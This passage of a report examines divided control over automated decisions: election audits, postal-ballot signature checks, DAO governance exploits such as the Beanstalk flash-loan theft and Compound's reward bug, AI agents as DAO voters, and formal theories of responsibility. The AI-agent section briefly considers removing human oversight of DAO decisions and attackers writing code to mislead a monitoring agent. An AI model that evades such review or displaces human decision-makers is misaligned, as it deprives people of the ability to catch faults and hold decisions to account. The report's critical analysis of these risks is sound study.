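Fuller and colleagues propose picking a physical ballot at random, reading the identifier the scanner printed on it, and looking up the machine's record. Their method includes a test for duplicate identifiers, because someone could otherwise hide false records behind identifiers that appear on no real ballot.

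Fuller and colleagues also show that the number of ballots sampled can be a poor measure of how much work an audit takes. Officials need an accurate manifest that does not come from the voting software, so they may have to handle every ballot just to count how many there are. In large states with moderate leads, Fuller and colleagues estimate that this takes up 95 to 99 per cent of the audit. They propose that officials weigh or measure the stacks, use the results to check the scanner's own batch sizes, and count only some batches exactly.

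### What American states require

The United States has no national auditing standard. According to the MIT Election Lab, all 50 states conduct some audit of the count, but as of August 2026 only seven required a risk-limiting audit. Another 36 required traditional audits, which check a sample but don't guarantee a particular chance of correcting a wrong result. Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits* counts 16 states that conduct risk-limiting audits. This number is higher presumably because some states hold them without being required to.

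In November 2026, Texas began its first risk-limiting audit under a 2021 mandate, after a US Senate race that the Democrat won by nearly 1.2 million of about 10 million votes. Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026) describes officials choosing the ballots with livestreamed rolls of ten-sided dice. The rolls prevent anyone who might have altered the count from knowing beforehand which ballots people will check. With ballot polling and a 5 per cent risk limit, an audit of a lead that size would need to check only about 420 ballots.

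A report carried by CTVotersCount, a campaign for better election audits, argues that the audits in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Nevada do not meet the requirements of a true risk-limiting audit. It objects, among other things, that Pennsylvania audited only the contest for state treasurer in 2024, although a court settlement covers all contests. That audit could not confirm who had won the others. In 2026 Pennsylvania audited the governor's race, the only contested statewide one, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026). Counties there must also recount 2 per cent of their ballots or 2,000, whichever is fewer.

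### Objections to machines, and how well people count

One technical objection concerns machine-printed ballots. In Georgia, most in-person voters choose on a touch screen, which prints a list of their choices and a QR code. The scanner counts the code, which voters cannot read, rather than the list. Even if officials audit the list, it is good evidence only if voters checked it before casting their ballots.

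Rivest accepts systems that mark ballots by machine as software independent because he assumes enough voters will check the printout. Stark does not regard machine-marked ballots as a trustworthy record at all. Stark's position is safer, because if voters fail to notice a wrong name on the printout, no later audit can recover the vote they meant to cast. Georgia's legislature has banned QR codes from the official count, but in June 2026 it postponed the ban, until 2028 according to Verified Voting's *Post-Election Audits News*.

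CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026) reports 204 discrepancies among 4.2 million ballots in November 2026, only 14 of them on ballots printed by the touch-screen machines. This suggests that the scanners read printed ballots accurately, but it does not show that the machines printed what voters chose.

Some critics distrust counting machines in general. After complaints about the machines in 2024, Wyoming's legislature required counties to hand count 5 per cent of ballots in certain races in 2026 and compare the results. All 23 counties confirmed the machine totals, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). Campbell County found ten discrepancies and attributed them all to its human counters, who most often misjudged whether a voter had marked too many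 candidates or none. The audit cost only about $500 in the more expensive counties and under $70 in one county with two counters.

Other comparisons show close agreement. In Georgia's audit of its June 2026 runoff, hand counts of 401 batches matched the machine counts on more than 99.99 per cent of votes, according to an official announcement in The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026). The Pennsylvania Department of State's *November 5, 2024, Risk-Limiting Audit Report* found seven discrepancies in 55 batches, none larger than two votes, and says such differences typically come from counting mistakes or unclear marks.

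People can interpret unusual ballot marks better than scanners can. High Plains Public Radio's *Kansas officials certify November election outcomes after close-race audits tweak totals* (2026) describes voters who circled a name or only partly filled in an oval. Human auditors could see what these voters meant. The state's elections director said that the machines had worked exactly as designed, but the design did not allow for such marks. The corrections came to fewer than 100 votes across three statewide races, the closest of which had a margin of 5,600 votes.

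None of this is a controlled test of accuracy. When the two counts differed, election officials or people working under them decided which was wrong, and they have some interest in defending their machines. The hand counters could also recount when their total differed from the machine's. A county that abandoned machines would lose that check and would have to count far more ballots by hand. The evidence supports using each count to test the other, and gives little reason to expect that a hand count alone would be more accurate.

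### One-sided authority over signatures

Before officials count a postal ballot, they must decide whether the right person sent it. In California the voter signs the envelope, and the county compares the signature with those in the voter's registration record. Software can do the comparison, but if it rejects a signature, *Signature Verification Technology* (California Code of Regulations, 2020) requires an official to compare the signatures by hand.

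The official cannot reject the ballot alone either, because the California Secretary of State's *California Code of Regulations* requires two different officials to agree beyond a reasonable doubt that the signature differs from all those on record in "multiple, significant, and obvious respects". Training slides published by the California Senate tell staff to interpret the rules in the voter's favour, since signatures change over time and people sign in a hurry.

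The software's authority is one-sided, since it may in effect accept a signature by itself but only people may reject one. The rule does not expressly let software accept alone, but it requires no human comparison when the software finds a match. The "la Caixa" Foundation divides authority over grant proposals in the same way, except that experts then read every proposal the software lets through. Once officials have separated a ballot from its envelope, nobody can find it again to remove it from the count.

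An example with invented figures shows which errors people can catch. Suppose a county receives 100,000 envelopes, 100 of them signed by someone other than the voter. The software rejects 10 per cent of the genuine signatures and 70 per cent of the false ones. Each official wrongly doubts 5 per cent of the genuine signatures they see and spots 80 per cent of the false ones. Their errors are independent.

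| | Genuine signatures | False signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Software accepts, and nobody looks | 89,910 | 30 |
| Software refuses, but officials accept | 9,965 | 25 |
| Software refuses, and both officials reject | 25 | 45 |

If the software could reject ballots by itself, 9,990 genuine voters would lose their votes. Review by two officials reduces this to 25 if their errors are independent. In practice the number would be higher because their errors would overlap, since both look at the same two signatures and may know that the software refused the match. Requiring both officials to agree before rejecting a ballot also lets through some false signatures that only one of them spotted. That seems acceptable given how many genuine voters it protects, but it would be harder to justify in a county with organised fraud.

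The county's records would make the software look nearly useless, because officials would overrule more than 99 per cent of its refusals, even though it caught 70 of the 100 false signatures. The county would have no record of the 30 it missed. If it relaxed the software's settings to save staff time, it would see refusals fall but would not see false acceptances rise.

Officials could check a random sample of accepted signatures, but they would need to look at about 9,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one of the 30 false ones. They would still have to recognise it as false, and a signature's resemblance to the one on file does not prove who wrote it. They would have to ask the voter to confirm it. Officials can check a scanner's count against the paper ballots, but the envelope holds no comparable independent evidence of who signed it.

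An audit of the count will not find these errors either, because it samples only ballots that officials have already accepted. The sample excludes wrongly rejected ballots, and auditors cannot tell wrongly accepted ones from valid votes. Voters who learn that the county rejected their ballots can object, but officials may discover a false acceptance only if the real voter later tries to vote.

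## Votes that software carries out automatically

After an election, officials can wait for an audit before they declare a winner, and people still have to carry out what the voters chose. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) can skip both steps. Its members vote on a change written as code, and if enough of them agree, software makes the change. Many DAOs control large sums of money, and a bad decision can empty an account within seconds.

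### From a vote to an action

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) keeps its rules and funds on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, cites an estimate that these organisations hold more than $30 billion. Votes usually come with tokens that anyone can buy, so a DAO's vote is more like a shareholders' meeting than an election. Members can vote directly or delegate their votes.

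Compound, a lending service run by a DAO, is a typical example. Compound's documentation for a version of its voting software called Governor Bravo sets out these steps:

1. Someone who controls at least 25,000 votes submits a proposal, including the code it would run.
2. Members have two days to review it. The software then records how many votes each member has, and tokens bought later do not count.
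3. Voting lasts three days. The proposal passes if a majority supports it and at least 400,000 votes are in favour (the quorum).
4. The proposal waits for two days in a program called the Timelock.
5. Anyone can then trigger the code.

The fifth step is fully automated even if a person triggers it, because that person does not have to judge the proposal and cannot change what the code does. Before that step, the proposer can cancel the proposal, and so can anyone else if the proposer's votes have fallen below the threshold. Other members who notice a problem during the last two days cannot change their votes, but they can withdraw their money. OpenZeppelin, whose software many DAOs use, says one purpose of the delay is to let members leave.

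Once the code has run, members can only pass another proposal, which may not recover money that has gone to an outsider. In 2016, after an attacker took about $50 million from an early fund called The DAO, most of the Ethereum community moved to an altered version of the blockchain that undid the theft, but few victims could expect that much cooperation.

Members may also approve something they did not intend to, because they usually read a description of a proposal while the software runs its code. In May 2023 members of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments, approved an attacker's proposal that copied an earlier, legitimate one but added a way to replace the code after the vote. A vote can also be altered before it reaches the blockchain. Feichtinger and colleagues describe a fault in Tally, a popular voting website, that for almost four months in 2021 turned votes against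 a proposal into votes in favour. Members who noticed could not retract their votes.

### Borrowed votes at Beanstalk

Beanstalk issued a digital currency, the Bean, that was meant to stay close to one dollar. Its DAO normally ran a proposal only after voting had closed, but it also had an emergency route, in which the software would run a proposal as soon as it was at least 24 hours old and had at least two-thirds of the votes.

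gmhacker.eth, in *Hack Analysis*, reconstructs how an attacker used that route in April 2022. The attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's funds to themselves, together with another to donate $250,000 to Ukraine, and waited a day. They then took out a flash loan of more than $1 billion. A flash loan requires no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. In that one transaction, the attacker deposited the borrowed money in Beanstalk, received votes for it, ran the proposal and repaid the loan. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), the attacker briefly held 80 per cent of the voting power.

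Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the developers' own account, says that the attacker stole about $77 million in users' assets at roughly 12:24 UTC on 17 April. Many reports give a loss of about $182 million, which includes Beanstalk's own currency, Beans. The team destroyed the Beans the attacker had taken, according to gmhacker.eth. Holders of the remaining Beans also lost heavily because the price fell to about 6.5 cents, according to Fortune (2022).

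Beanstalk had a 24-hour waiting period, but it came before the attacker obtained the votes. Anyone who checked the tally during that time would have seen a proposal with little support. The best chance of stopping the theft was for someone to read the code that day and alert the developers. They could evidently shut off the voting system, since they did so soon after the attack.

In a statement that The Paypers quotes, the project's leaders blamed their vote-counting method, which was not resistant to flash loans. Beanstalk Farms (2022) announced new rules in June that count only the votes members hold when a proposal opens, so a loan taken out the next day would be useless. Why nobody had fixed this earlier is less clear. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the auditing firm said the exploited code differed from the code it had reviewed,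 and that the developers disputed this. Audits often miss this kind of weakness. Feichtinger and colleagues found that audits concentrate on coding errors, although 14 of the 28 real incidents they studied involved someone gaining control of enough tokens.

### A slow repair at Compound

Compound's members approved Proposal 62, which changed how Compound paid rewards in its own token, COMP, by 729,781 votes to none. They did not know that the new code contained an error. After the software carried out the proposal on 29 September 2021, the error let some users claim far more COMP than they were due.

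The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported the unusual payments within hours, but nobody had the power to stop them. Compound's Pause Guardian, an address controlled by a group of members, can suspend deposits, new loans, transfers and the forced sale of borrowers' collateral, but not reward payments. Members had to put any repair through the full process, which took at least seven days, as Blockworks noted.

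They submitted Proposal 63 within hours to switch off the rewards temporarily. It passed, but its proposer cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other services that relied on claiming COMP. Proposal 64 patched the error on 8 October, nine days after the error took effect. In the meantime, someone moved another $68.8 million into the faulty program, which made more COMP available to claim, according to Crypto News Australia's *DeFi Protocol Compound Finance Looks to Restore Confidence by Passing Repair Bug*.

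Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reports that by 14 October users had returned about 163,000 wrongly claimed COMP, while about 200,000 more remained outstanding. Users had therefore returned roughly 45 per cent of the misallocated tokens, although the software could not force them to.

The one benefit of the week's delay was that it gave the proposer of Proposal 63, a hurried repair with a serious flaw of its own, time to withdraw it. If Compound had let members change the code immediately, they might have stopped the overpayments on the first day but broken several other services.

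### When a waiting period protects

Let *W* be the time between the publication of a proposal's code and its execution, *D* the time it takes someone to detect a fault, and *R* the time it takes to respond. The waiting period can prevent the harm only if

*D* + *R* < *W*

At Compound, *W* was seven days, but *D* was longer, since nobody seems to have found the error until the code was running. At Beanstalk, *W* was one day for anyone who read the code, but zero for anyone who waited for a suspicious number of votes.

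A long voting period doesn't help if nobody is monitoring the proposals. Synthetify, a DAO that had been inactive for months, allowed seven days for voting. In 2023 an attacker tested whether its members were paying attention by submitting more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months. Nobody else voted on them, so the attacker submitted one that took the DAO's funds, and it passed without opposition.

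Members also need an effective way to respond. Later that year, an attacker bought enough tokens in Indexed Finance, another fading DAO, to propose taking over its remaining funds. A founder warned the members, who narrowly voted the proposal down. Six days after the first attempt, a different attacker tried with more tokens, and the members could not outvote this attacker. The members' only remaining defence was a proposal they had made earlier to lock the funds away permanently. The attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000.

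The wait before an approved proposal takes effect also delays corrections. Suppose that four of a DAO's proposals each year contain an error that steadily loses money, and that review and voting take five days, as at Compound. If approved proposals then wait two days, members catch one error in time. Each of the other three loses money for seven days, even if members notice it immediately, because the repair must go through the same process. That makes 21 days of losses in total. If the wait is seven days, each repair takes 12 days. The total falls to 12 days if the longer wait lets members catch three of the errors, but rises to 24, more than with the shorter wait, if they catch only two.

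This calculation applies to errors like Compound's, which do more damage the longer they last. A thief who empties the treasury does all the damage at once, so a quick repair afterwards helps little. DAOs that mainly fear theft therefore have more reason to accept long waits. After the Compound error, however, Tally suggested in a newsletter that shorter delays might make sense while voting power was still concentrated enough to make a hostile takeover less likely. But concentration also creates a risk. Feichtinger and colleagues found three DAOs in which a single delegate controlled most of the delegated votes.

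### Guardians and emergency councils

One way around the trade-off is to let a few people stop things quickly while changes still take a week. California's signature checks on postal ballots are similarly one-sided. DAOs differ in how much power they give the people who can stop things.

| Safeguard | Power given to a few people | Limits on that power | How members hold them to account |
|---|---|---|---|
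| Waiting period | None | Not needed | Not needed |
| Guardian with a veto | Cancel a proposal before it runs | Cannot pass a proposal by veto | Replace the guardian, if the rules allow it |
| Compound's Pause Guardian | Suspend four functions | Cannot restart them, or stop users withdrawing money or repaying loans | Choose who holds the role |
| Beanstalk's emergency group | Make urgent fixes, cancel transactions and replace its own members without a vote | Needs a vote for ordinary changes | Receive public notice of urgent fixes |

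A guardian with a veto is on the loop, so the veto adds nothing against a fault that the guardian misses. It would have helped at Compound only if the guardian had found the error in Proposal 62 before 29 September. Vetoes can also stop good proposals, and in the worst case members can pass only what the guardian tolerates. A guardian could even veto its own removal unless the rules prevent it. Compound's move to Governor Bravo removed an earlier guardian, according to Tally. A later plan for new voting software, also published on Tally, included a Proposal Guardian but gave the DAO control over the role. (A guardian who could have stopped a harmful proposal may also share responsibility for it, a question for the next section.)

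Beanstalk went further after the attack and replaced automatic execution with a multisig, an account that acts only when enough of the people who hold its keys sign. Beanstalk's rules require a vote before the keyholders make ordinary changes, but members vote outside the blockchain, so the software does not force the keyholders to obey. Their instructions, posted on the voting platform Goverland, are to follow the result unless a flash loan or similar attack has distorted it. The keyholders therefore have to judge whether a vote was genuine. That judgment would have defeated the 2022 attacker, but it could also give the keyholders an excuse to ignore a result they dislike.

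Such people can be hard to hold to account. A proposal on Goverland for a second Beanstalk multisig would keep its keyholders anonymous, even from one another, to make collusion harder. Only Publius, the project's pseudonymous founders, would know who they were. The proposal also provides for a coded list of keyholders, which can later prove who was on it without revealing the names in advance. Members can question an anonymous group's decisions, but they would struggle to impose consequences on any individual, so the keyholders would hardly be accountable in Bovens's sense.

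The case for accepting these risks is speed. *Legitimate Overrides*, an analysis posted on an Ethereum research forum, examined 705 incidents and found that small groups of keyholders contained an attack in a median of about 30 minutes, whereas votes on the blockchain took days. The groups also protected 2.5 times as much money as the votes did. These findings are observational, and projects with emergency groups may differ in other ways from those without.

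*Legitimate Overrides* weighs this speed against its costs with a simple formula, in which the expected cost of a safeguard is

*C* + Σ *p*(*Td* + *b*)

Here *C* is the ongoing cost of giving a few people special powers. For each type of attack, *p* is its probability, *T* is the time needed to contain it, *d* is the damage per hour and *b* is the disruption the intervention causes. If an attack drains $1 million an hour, stopping it after 30 minutes instead of three days saves up to $71.5 million. But if a theft is completed in a single transaction, as at Beanstalk, 30 minutes is too long, and an emergency group can prevent the theft only by noticing the proposal beforehand.

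### AI agents as voters and delegates

Few members pay close attention to proposals. Across the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues examined in March 2024, only about 5 per cent of all tokens were used in an average vote. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) suggests that AI agents could analyse proposals and vote on time when people would forget, but warns that whoever controls the best agents could gain too much influence. These agents resemble the AI representatives on Habermolt, except that their votes can move money directly.

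There is much more discussion of this idea than evidence of its use. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, classified 855 blockchain projects connected with AI, using data updated to 1 September 2026. Of the 750 with usable descriptions, 91 mentioned governance, and 44 did so in a sentence that also mentioned an agent. The researchers read those sentences and found that 23 concerned ordinary voting rights for holders of the project's token, 11 concerned rules for controlling agents, and only ten described agents that take part in governance, including a voting delegate called Governatooorr and an investment DAO led by an agent.

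The count of ten may overstate the number of working systems, because it is based on the projects' descriptions of themselves, not on records of votes. But it could also miss privately run agents, because the sample covers only projects with a traded token. Excluding one large general-purpose blockchain, the projects in this group were worth $50 million, or about 0.3 per cent of the value of all those classified.

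Other work from this period consists of simulations and designs. In *DAO-AI* (2025), an AI agent cast simulated votes on past proposals and matched the final outcome about 93 per cent of the time. This is less impressive if members approve most proposals anyway. All four completed votes in Compound's October 2021 digest went in favour, so a program that always voted yes would have matched every one, including the vote for the faulty Proposal 62. *DAO-AI* also reports that markets responded at least about as well to the decisions its agent endorsed as to those that people approved, but traders may not know about a fault in the code either.

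*QOC DAO* (2025) proposes a gradual move to full automation. In the last stage, AI agents modelled on different stakeholders score each proposal against weighted criteria, and the DAO accepts the total as its decision without human oversight. The paper describes the result as unbiased, which is doubtful if the agents run on the same model and so share many of its errors. Removing the human vote would also remove one of the few chances for someone to notice that the code does not match its description.

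*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) suggests a limit on the share of voting power that AI agents may hold, and observes that no current DAO enforces one. A limit would be difficult to enforce because a DAO can identify voters only by their blockchain addresses. One person can create many addresses, and the record of a vote doesn't show whether a person or a program cast it.

AI agents might do more good if, instead of voting, they read every proposal's code and warned members of problems. This would shorten *D*, the time needed to detect a fault, and leave the decision with people. An agent that flagged Beanstalk's proposal on the first day could have given the developers most of the 24 hours to shut off voting. But false alarms would use up members' attention, and an attacker might write code that misled the agent. Shen and colleagues looked for projects that use agents in a related way, to check whether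 the software has carried out a passed proposal correctly, and found none that reported doing so in production.

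## Who is responsible when control is divided

After a wrong decision, each person who helped make it can often name someone else who could have stopped it. A reviewer can point to the software that recommended the result, a committee member to the colleagues who voted the same way, and a DAO's voters to a guardian who did not use its veto. Logicians and philosophers have proposed several ways to decide who is responsible, and these can give different answers for the same committee.

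### Who could have prevented the outcome

Under a widely used principle, people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated it in these terms in 1969, but described cases in which he thought it failed.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, make the principle precise for decisions in which agents act in turn, each knowing what the earlier ones did. An agent can be a person, a body such as a parliament, or a program. They model the decision as a tree in which one agent chooses at each branching point and each path ends in an outcome. An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path to that outcome, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did.

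To test whether agent *a* is responsible for outcome *o*, one works backwards from the ends of the tree and marks the points from which *a* could have prevented *o*:

1. Mark every end point that has a different outcome.
2. Where *a* chooses, mark the point if at least one option leads to a marked point.
3. Where someone else chooses, mark the point only if every option leads to a marked point.

If the decision's path passes through a marked point, *a* is responsible. Suppose the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto. Both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have saved it by signing it and Congress by overriding the veto.

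### Four ways to run the screen

Suppose the grants committee's software flags a sound application as weak, and the foundation rejects it. Applications without a flag go straight to the expert reviewers. The software could therefore have prevented the rejection in all four versions below, and it is responsible in all of them if programs count as agents. The people involved differ between versions.

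If the software decides alone, no person at the screening stage is responsible. If only people count as agents, this is a responsibility gap, a harmful outcome for which nobody is responsible.

If one reviewer can override the flag, that reviewer is responsible, because they could have reinstated the application.

In the third version, three reviewers look at the flag in turn, and the rejection stands only if none of them vetoes it. All three are responsible, including the first, who had two colleagues still to come but could have blocked the rejection alone.

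In the fourth, the three reviewers vote at the same time by secret ballot, and the majority decides. No reviewer could have guaranteed that the application would survive, because the other two might have outvoted them, so none of the three is responsible, even if they all voted to reject it. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, give the example of three people who vote unanimously to kill a cat, and accept that most people would hold all three responsible.

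Voting aloud in turn does not solve the problem. If the first two reviewers vote to reject, the third cannot change the result. The second could not have guaranteed approval either, because the third might still have voted to reject. The third becomes responsible for the result only when the first two disagree.

*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) describes another definition, "passive responsibility", under which an agent is responsible if they could have changed the outcome while everyone else acted as they did. Both members of the majority are then responsible after a two-to-one vote to reject, but nobody is responsible after a unanimous vote, which seems backwards. Under a "best-effort" definition, which Mohsen and Naumov also discuss, all three voters are responsible after a unanimous vote because each could have cast a vote that gave the application a better chance.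 That fits ordinary judgement much better, but Mohsen and Naumov point out that the definition makes sense only when everyone acts once and at the same time.

### What it takes to have one responsible agent

Naumov and Tao say that a decision process allows diffusion of responsibility if two or more agents can be responsible for the same outcome. They prove that when two agents act in turn, the only way to prevent this is to make one of them a dictator, an agent who can guarantee any possible outcome whatever the other does.

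For example, in the version with one reviewer, the software and the reviewer share responsibility for the wrongful rejection. Neither is a dictator, since the reviewer has no power over applications that the software lets through. If the foundation also allowed the reviewer to reject those, the reviewer would control every result. The software would no longer be responsible, because letting the application through would not have guaranteed its survival.

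With more than two agents, a process that avoids diffusion of responsibility must be what Naumov and Tao call an elected dictatorship. Every path through the process reaches a point at which one agent can choose any outcome, though that agent may differ between paths. The agents need not hold a vote. For example, a committee could send each application to either a science officer or a finance officer, who makes the final decision. The committee cannot guarantee a particular result, and the officer who receives the application is solely responsible for what happens to it.

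These theorems don't cover secret ballots, which avoid diffusion without a dictator but can leave gaps. In a companion paper, *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao prove that a yes-or-no decision has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship, provided everyone knows what has happened so far. This result also covers simultaneous votes. It no longer holds with three possible outcomes, so a committee that can also return an application for correction has more ways to avoid gaps.

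In one of their examples, a dean can decide a question personally or leave it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. The dean is always responsible, and the committee members never are. By the same reasoning, a foundation director who could have decided an application personally but left it to the software is responsible for the rejection. The gap in the first version therefore depends on where one starts the tree.

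Even if we start earlier, not everyone who made a relevant choice counts as responsible. A director who could choose only between the software and the three voters is not responsible, because the voters might also have rejected the application. The person who set the software's threshold is responsible if they could have set it to flag nothing, even though that would have made the screen pointless.

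### Designing for several responsible agents

Mohsen and Naumov want more than one agent to be responsible, at least for harmful outcomes. A decision process has peer *k*-oversight if each harmful outcome has at least *k* responsible agents. If the harm is wrongful rejection, the foundation has 3-oversight by people with the three vetoes, but no oversight by people with the secret ballot.

They prove that if a process has *k*-oversight, a designer can redistribute its decisions among just *k* agents and keep the same level of oversight. Their example is a company with six factories on three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste in one of two lakes, four factories can reach each lake, and the fish in a lake die only if all four use it. The company first divides the factories among three AI agents, giving each agent two. If the fish in any lake die, two of the agents are responsible.

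Two agents with three factories each can provide the same guarantee if the company divides the factories suitably. Either agent can send one load to each lake. The other agent's factories can then add at most two loads to any lake, for a total of three, so the fish survive. Since either agent alone could have saved the fish, both are responsible if the fish die.

The proof assigns each point in the process a number that acts as a safety margin. Harmful outcomes have a margin of zero, one choice can lower the margin by at most one, and whoever chooses always has an option that does not lower it. If a process starts with a margin of three and ends in harm, some choice must therefore have lowered the margin at each of the levels three, two and one. If a different agent controls the choices at each level, all three agents lowered the margin when they could have avoided it. Mohsen and Naumov also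 give an efficient algorithm that finds such a division of control or shows that none exists.

An organisation may not be able to follow the algorithm's answer, because the algorithm allows any agent to be assigned any decision. A finance officer cannot judge a cancer trial, and the law may reserve some decisions for particular people. The algorithm also counts agents without considering whether they make the same mistakes. Mohsen and Naumov say that 2-oversight protects against one rogue agent, but three AI reviewers running on the same model could count as three separate agents and all miss the same error.

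### When shared responsibility helps

Naumov and Tao treat shared responsibility as a defect because, after a harm has occurred, several agents can pass the blame around in a circle. Mohsen and Naumov see it as a safeguard, since each responsible agent is one more that could have prevented the harm.

The safeguard works if the reviewers check independently. Suppose each of the three reviewers misses half of the wrongful rejections. If their mistakes are independent, only 12.5 per cent of the wrongful rejections get past all three. But if the second and third sign whatever the first has signed, 50 per cent get through, the same as with one reviewer. The foundation still formally has 3-oversight, because all three are responsible under the definition. In that case Naumov and Tao's objection is right, since the extra reviewers prevent no errors and make it harder to say who should answer for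 the ones that occur.

California's rule on postal ballots seems a good use of shared responsibility. Either official can save a ballot by accepting its signature, so both are responsible for a wrongful rejection. But this arrangement protects only against wrongful rejections. If each of the foundation's three reviewers wrongly reinstates 5 per cent of weak applications, about 14 per cent will get through. When the first reviewer reinstates a weak application, nobody is responsible, because no one could have guaranteed its rejection.

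Naumov and Tao find the same asymmetry in the American procedure for launching Minuteman missiles. The President must authorise a launch, and two officers must then turn keys that are 12 feet apart. All three are responsible for a launch. If the President fails to order one after an attack, nobody is responsible, because either officer could have refused to turn a key. Requiring several people to agree makes sense when acting wrongly is much worse than failing to act. When delay or inaction causes the harm, as it did during the week Compound needed to repair its payments, it is usually better to give one person clear authority.

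### Power without time or information

The definition has a serious weakness because it counts a formal power to override as the ability to do otherwise, even if the person lacked the time or information to use it well. Under this definition, an officer who must sign 100 rejections in eight minutes is responsible for every wrongful one, because the officer could have reinstated any one of them.

The definition is easier to apply when an option does not exist than when a person has an option but no way of knowing when to use it. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, ran a simulated drone-monitoring task in which an AI system left some overseers with only one of six possible actions. These overseers could not do otherwise, and the definition gives the right answer for them.

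Naumov and Tao address this in their companion paper by adding a knowledge condition. In their example, Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob draws one. Bob is responsible under the original definition because he could have drawn the other straw, but he had no way of knowing which was which. Their revised definition, epistemic responsibility, also requires that the agent knew how to prevent the outcome.

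The revision excuses the signing officer only if harm means any wrong result, including the acceptance of a weak application. If harm means only a wrongful rejection, even an officer who sees nothing but reference numbers knows how to prevent it, by reinstating everybody. Under the broader definition, reinstating everybody no longer works, and the officer is not responsible because they cannot tell which applications are weak. Mohsen and Naumov make a similar choice in another example, where they define harm as dead fish in any lake so that a factory cannot escape responsibility by saving one lake at the expense of another.

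Under the revised definition, careless officers are still responsible if they could have opened the file and would have recognised the mistake. Opening the file was the first step of a strategy that they knew, even if they knew nothing about the application when they signed.

Limits on time need similar treatment. At twenty minutes a file, an officer can read 21 files in a seven-hour day. If the software flags 100, the officer has time to read any particular file but not all of them. Judging each file separately makes the officer responsible for every mistake. If the tree instead covers the whole day's work, with 21 readings to allocate, the officer had no strategy that would have got all 100 right, although the manager who set the workload may have had one.

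By the same analysis, a DAO's guardian who could have vetoed a harmful proposal is counterfactually responsible for it. Under the revised definition, the guardian is responsible only if they also knew of the fault or could have found it in time. Compound's Pause Guardian was not responsible for the overpayments under either definition, because it had no power to stop them.

### Software that nobody could predict

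Another problem arises when the agent that had control is not the kind of thing people can blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for this in 2004. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* summarises his argument that a system that learns cannot bear blame because it is not a moral agent, and that its programmers cannot either if it has learned to behave in ways they could not foresee.

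This gap differs from the one in the secret ballot, where every voter is a moral agent but none has enough power over the outcome. It also applies to fewer systems than people sometimes think. Michigan's MiDAS, for example, followed fixed rules, so its fraud findings were predictable. Matthias's argument would fit better if the grants software had learned from old reviews and begun to reject good proposals for reasons its developers could not have anticipated. Even then, somebody chose to let an unpredictable system reject proposals without a check, and the risk of doing so was foreseeable.

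*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* reports Daniel Tigard's argument that there is no responsibility gap. If responsibility traces back to a person, that person fills the supposed gap, and if it does not, nobody can fittingly be held responsible and it is a mistake to demand that someone be. This may be right about blame, but a rejected applicant still needs someone who is accountable for the decision in Bovens's sense, whether or not anyone was at fault.

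### The operator who takes the blame

People often still find someone to blame when control is divided. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that it tends to be the person nearest the machine, even if they had little control over it. Elish calls this human operator a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

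One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the Pitot tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew responded wrongly. The French investigators cited the crew's actions, gaps in training and the aircraft's feedback to the pilots, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them. The autopilot had met its certification standard by handing control back, so formally only the pilots had failed.

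Elish finds the pattern again in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The police chief nevertheless said early on that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. (The driver may have been looking at her phone. Elish's claim is that operators take too much of the blame, not that they deserve none.)

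The human operator is not always blamed when an automated system fails. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and news coverage blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer when the story became public. This suggests that a reviewer who had the case file open is more likely to be blamed than one who saw only a number, even though better information makes review more effective.

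*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse whose job is to check a medical chatbot and who takes the blame for missing its dangerous advice. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) adds that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue, and that blaming the operator is unfair if the role was too demanding. Suppliers can also use the operator's involvement as a defence, as the contractors did in the Michigan litigation.

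### Meaningful human control

Elish describes who gets blamed in practice, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to specify what control a person needs before it is fair to hold them responsible. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, but they intend the theory to cover other systems too. Being in the loop is not enough, because a person may have the power to intervene but lack the information or capacity to respond properly.

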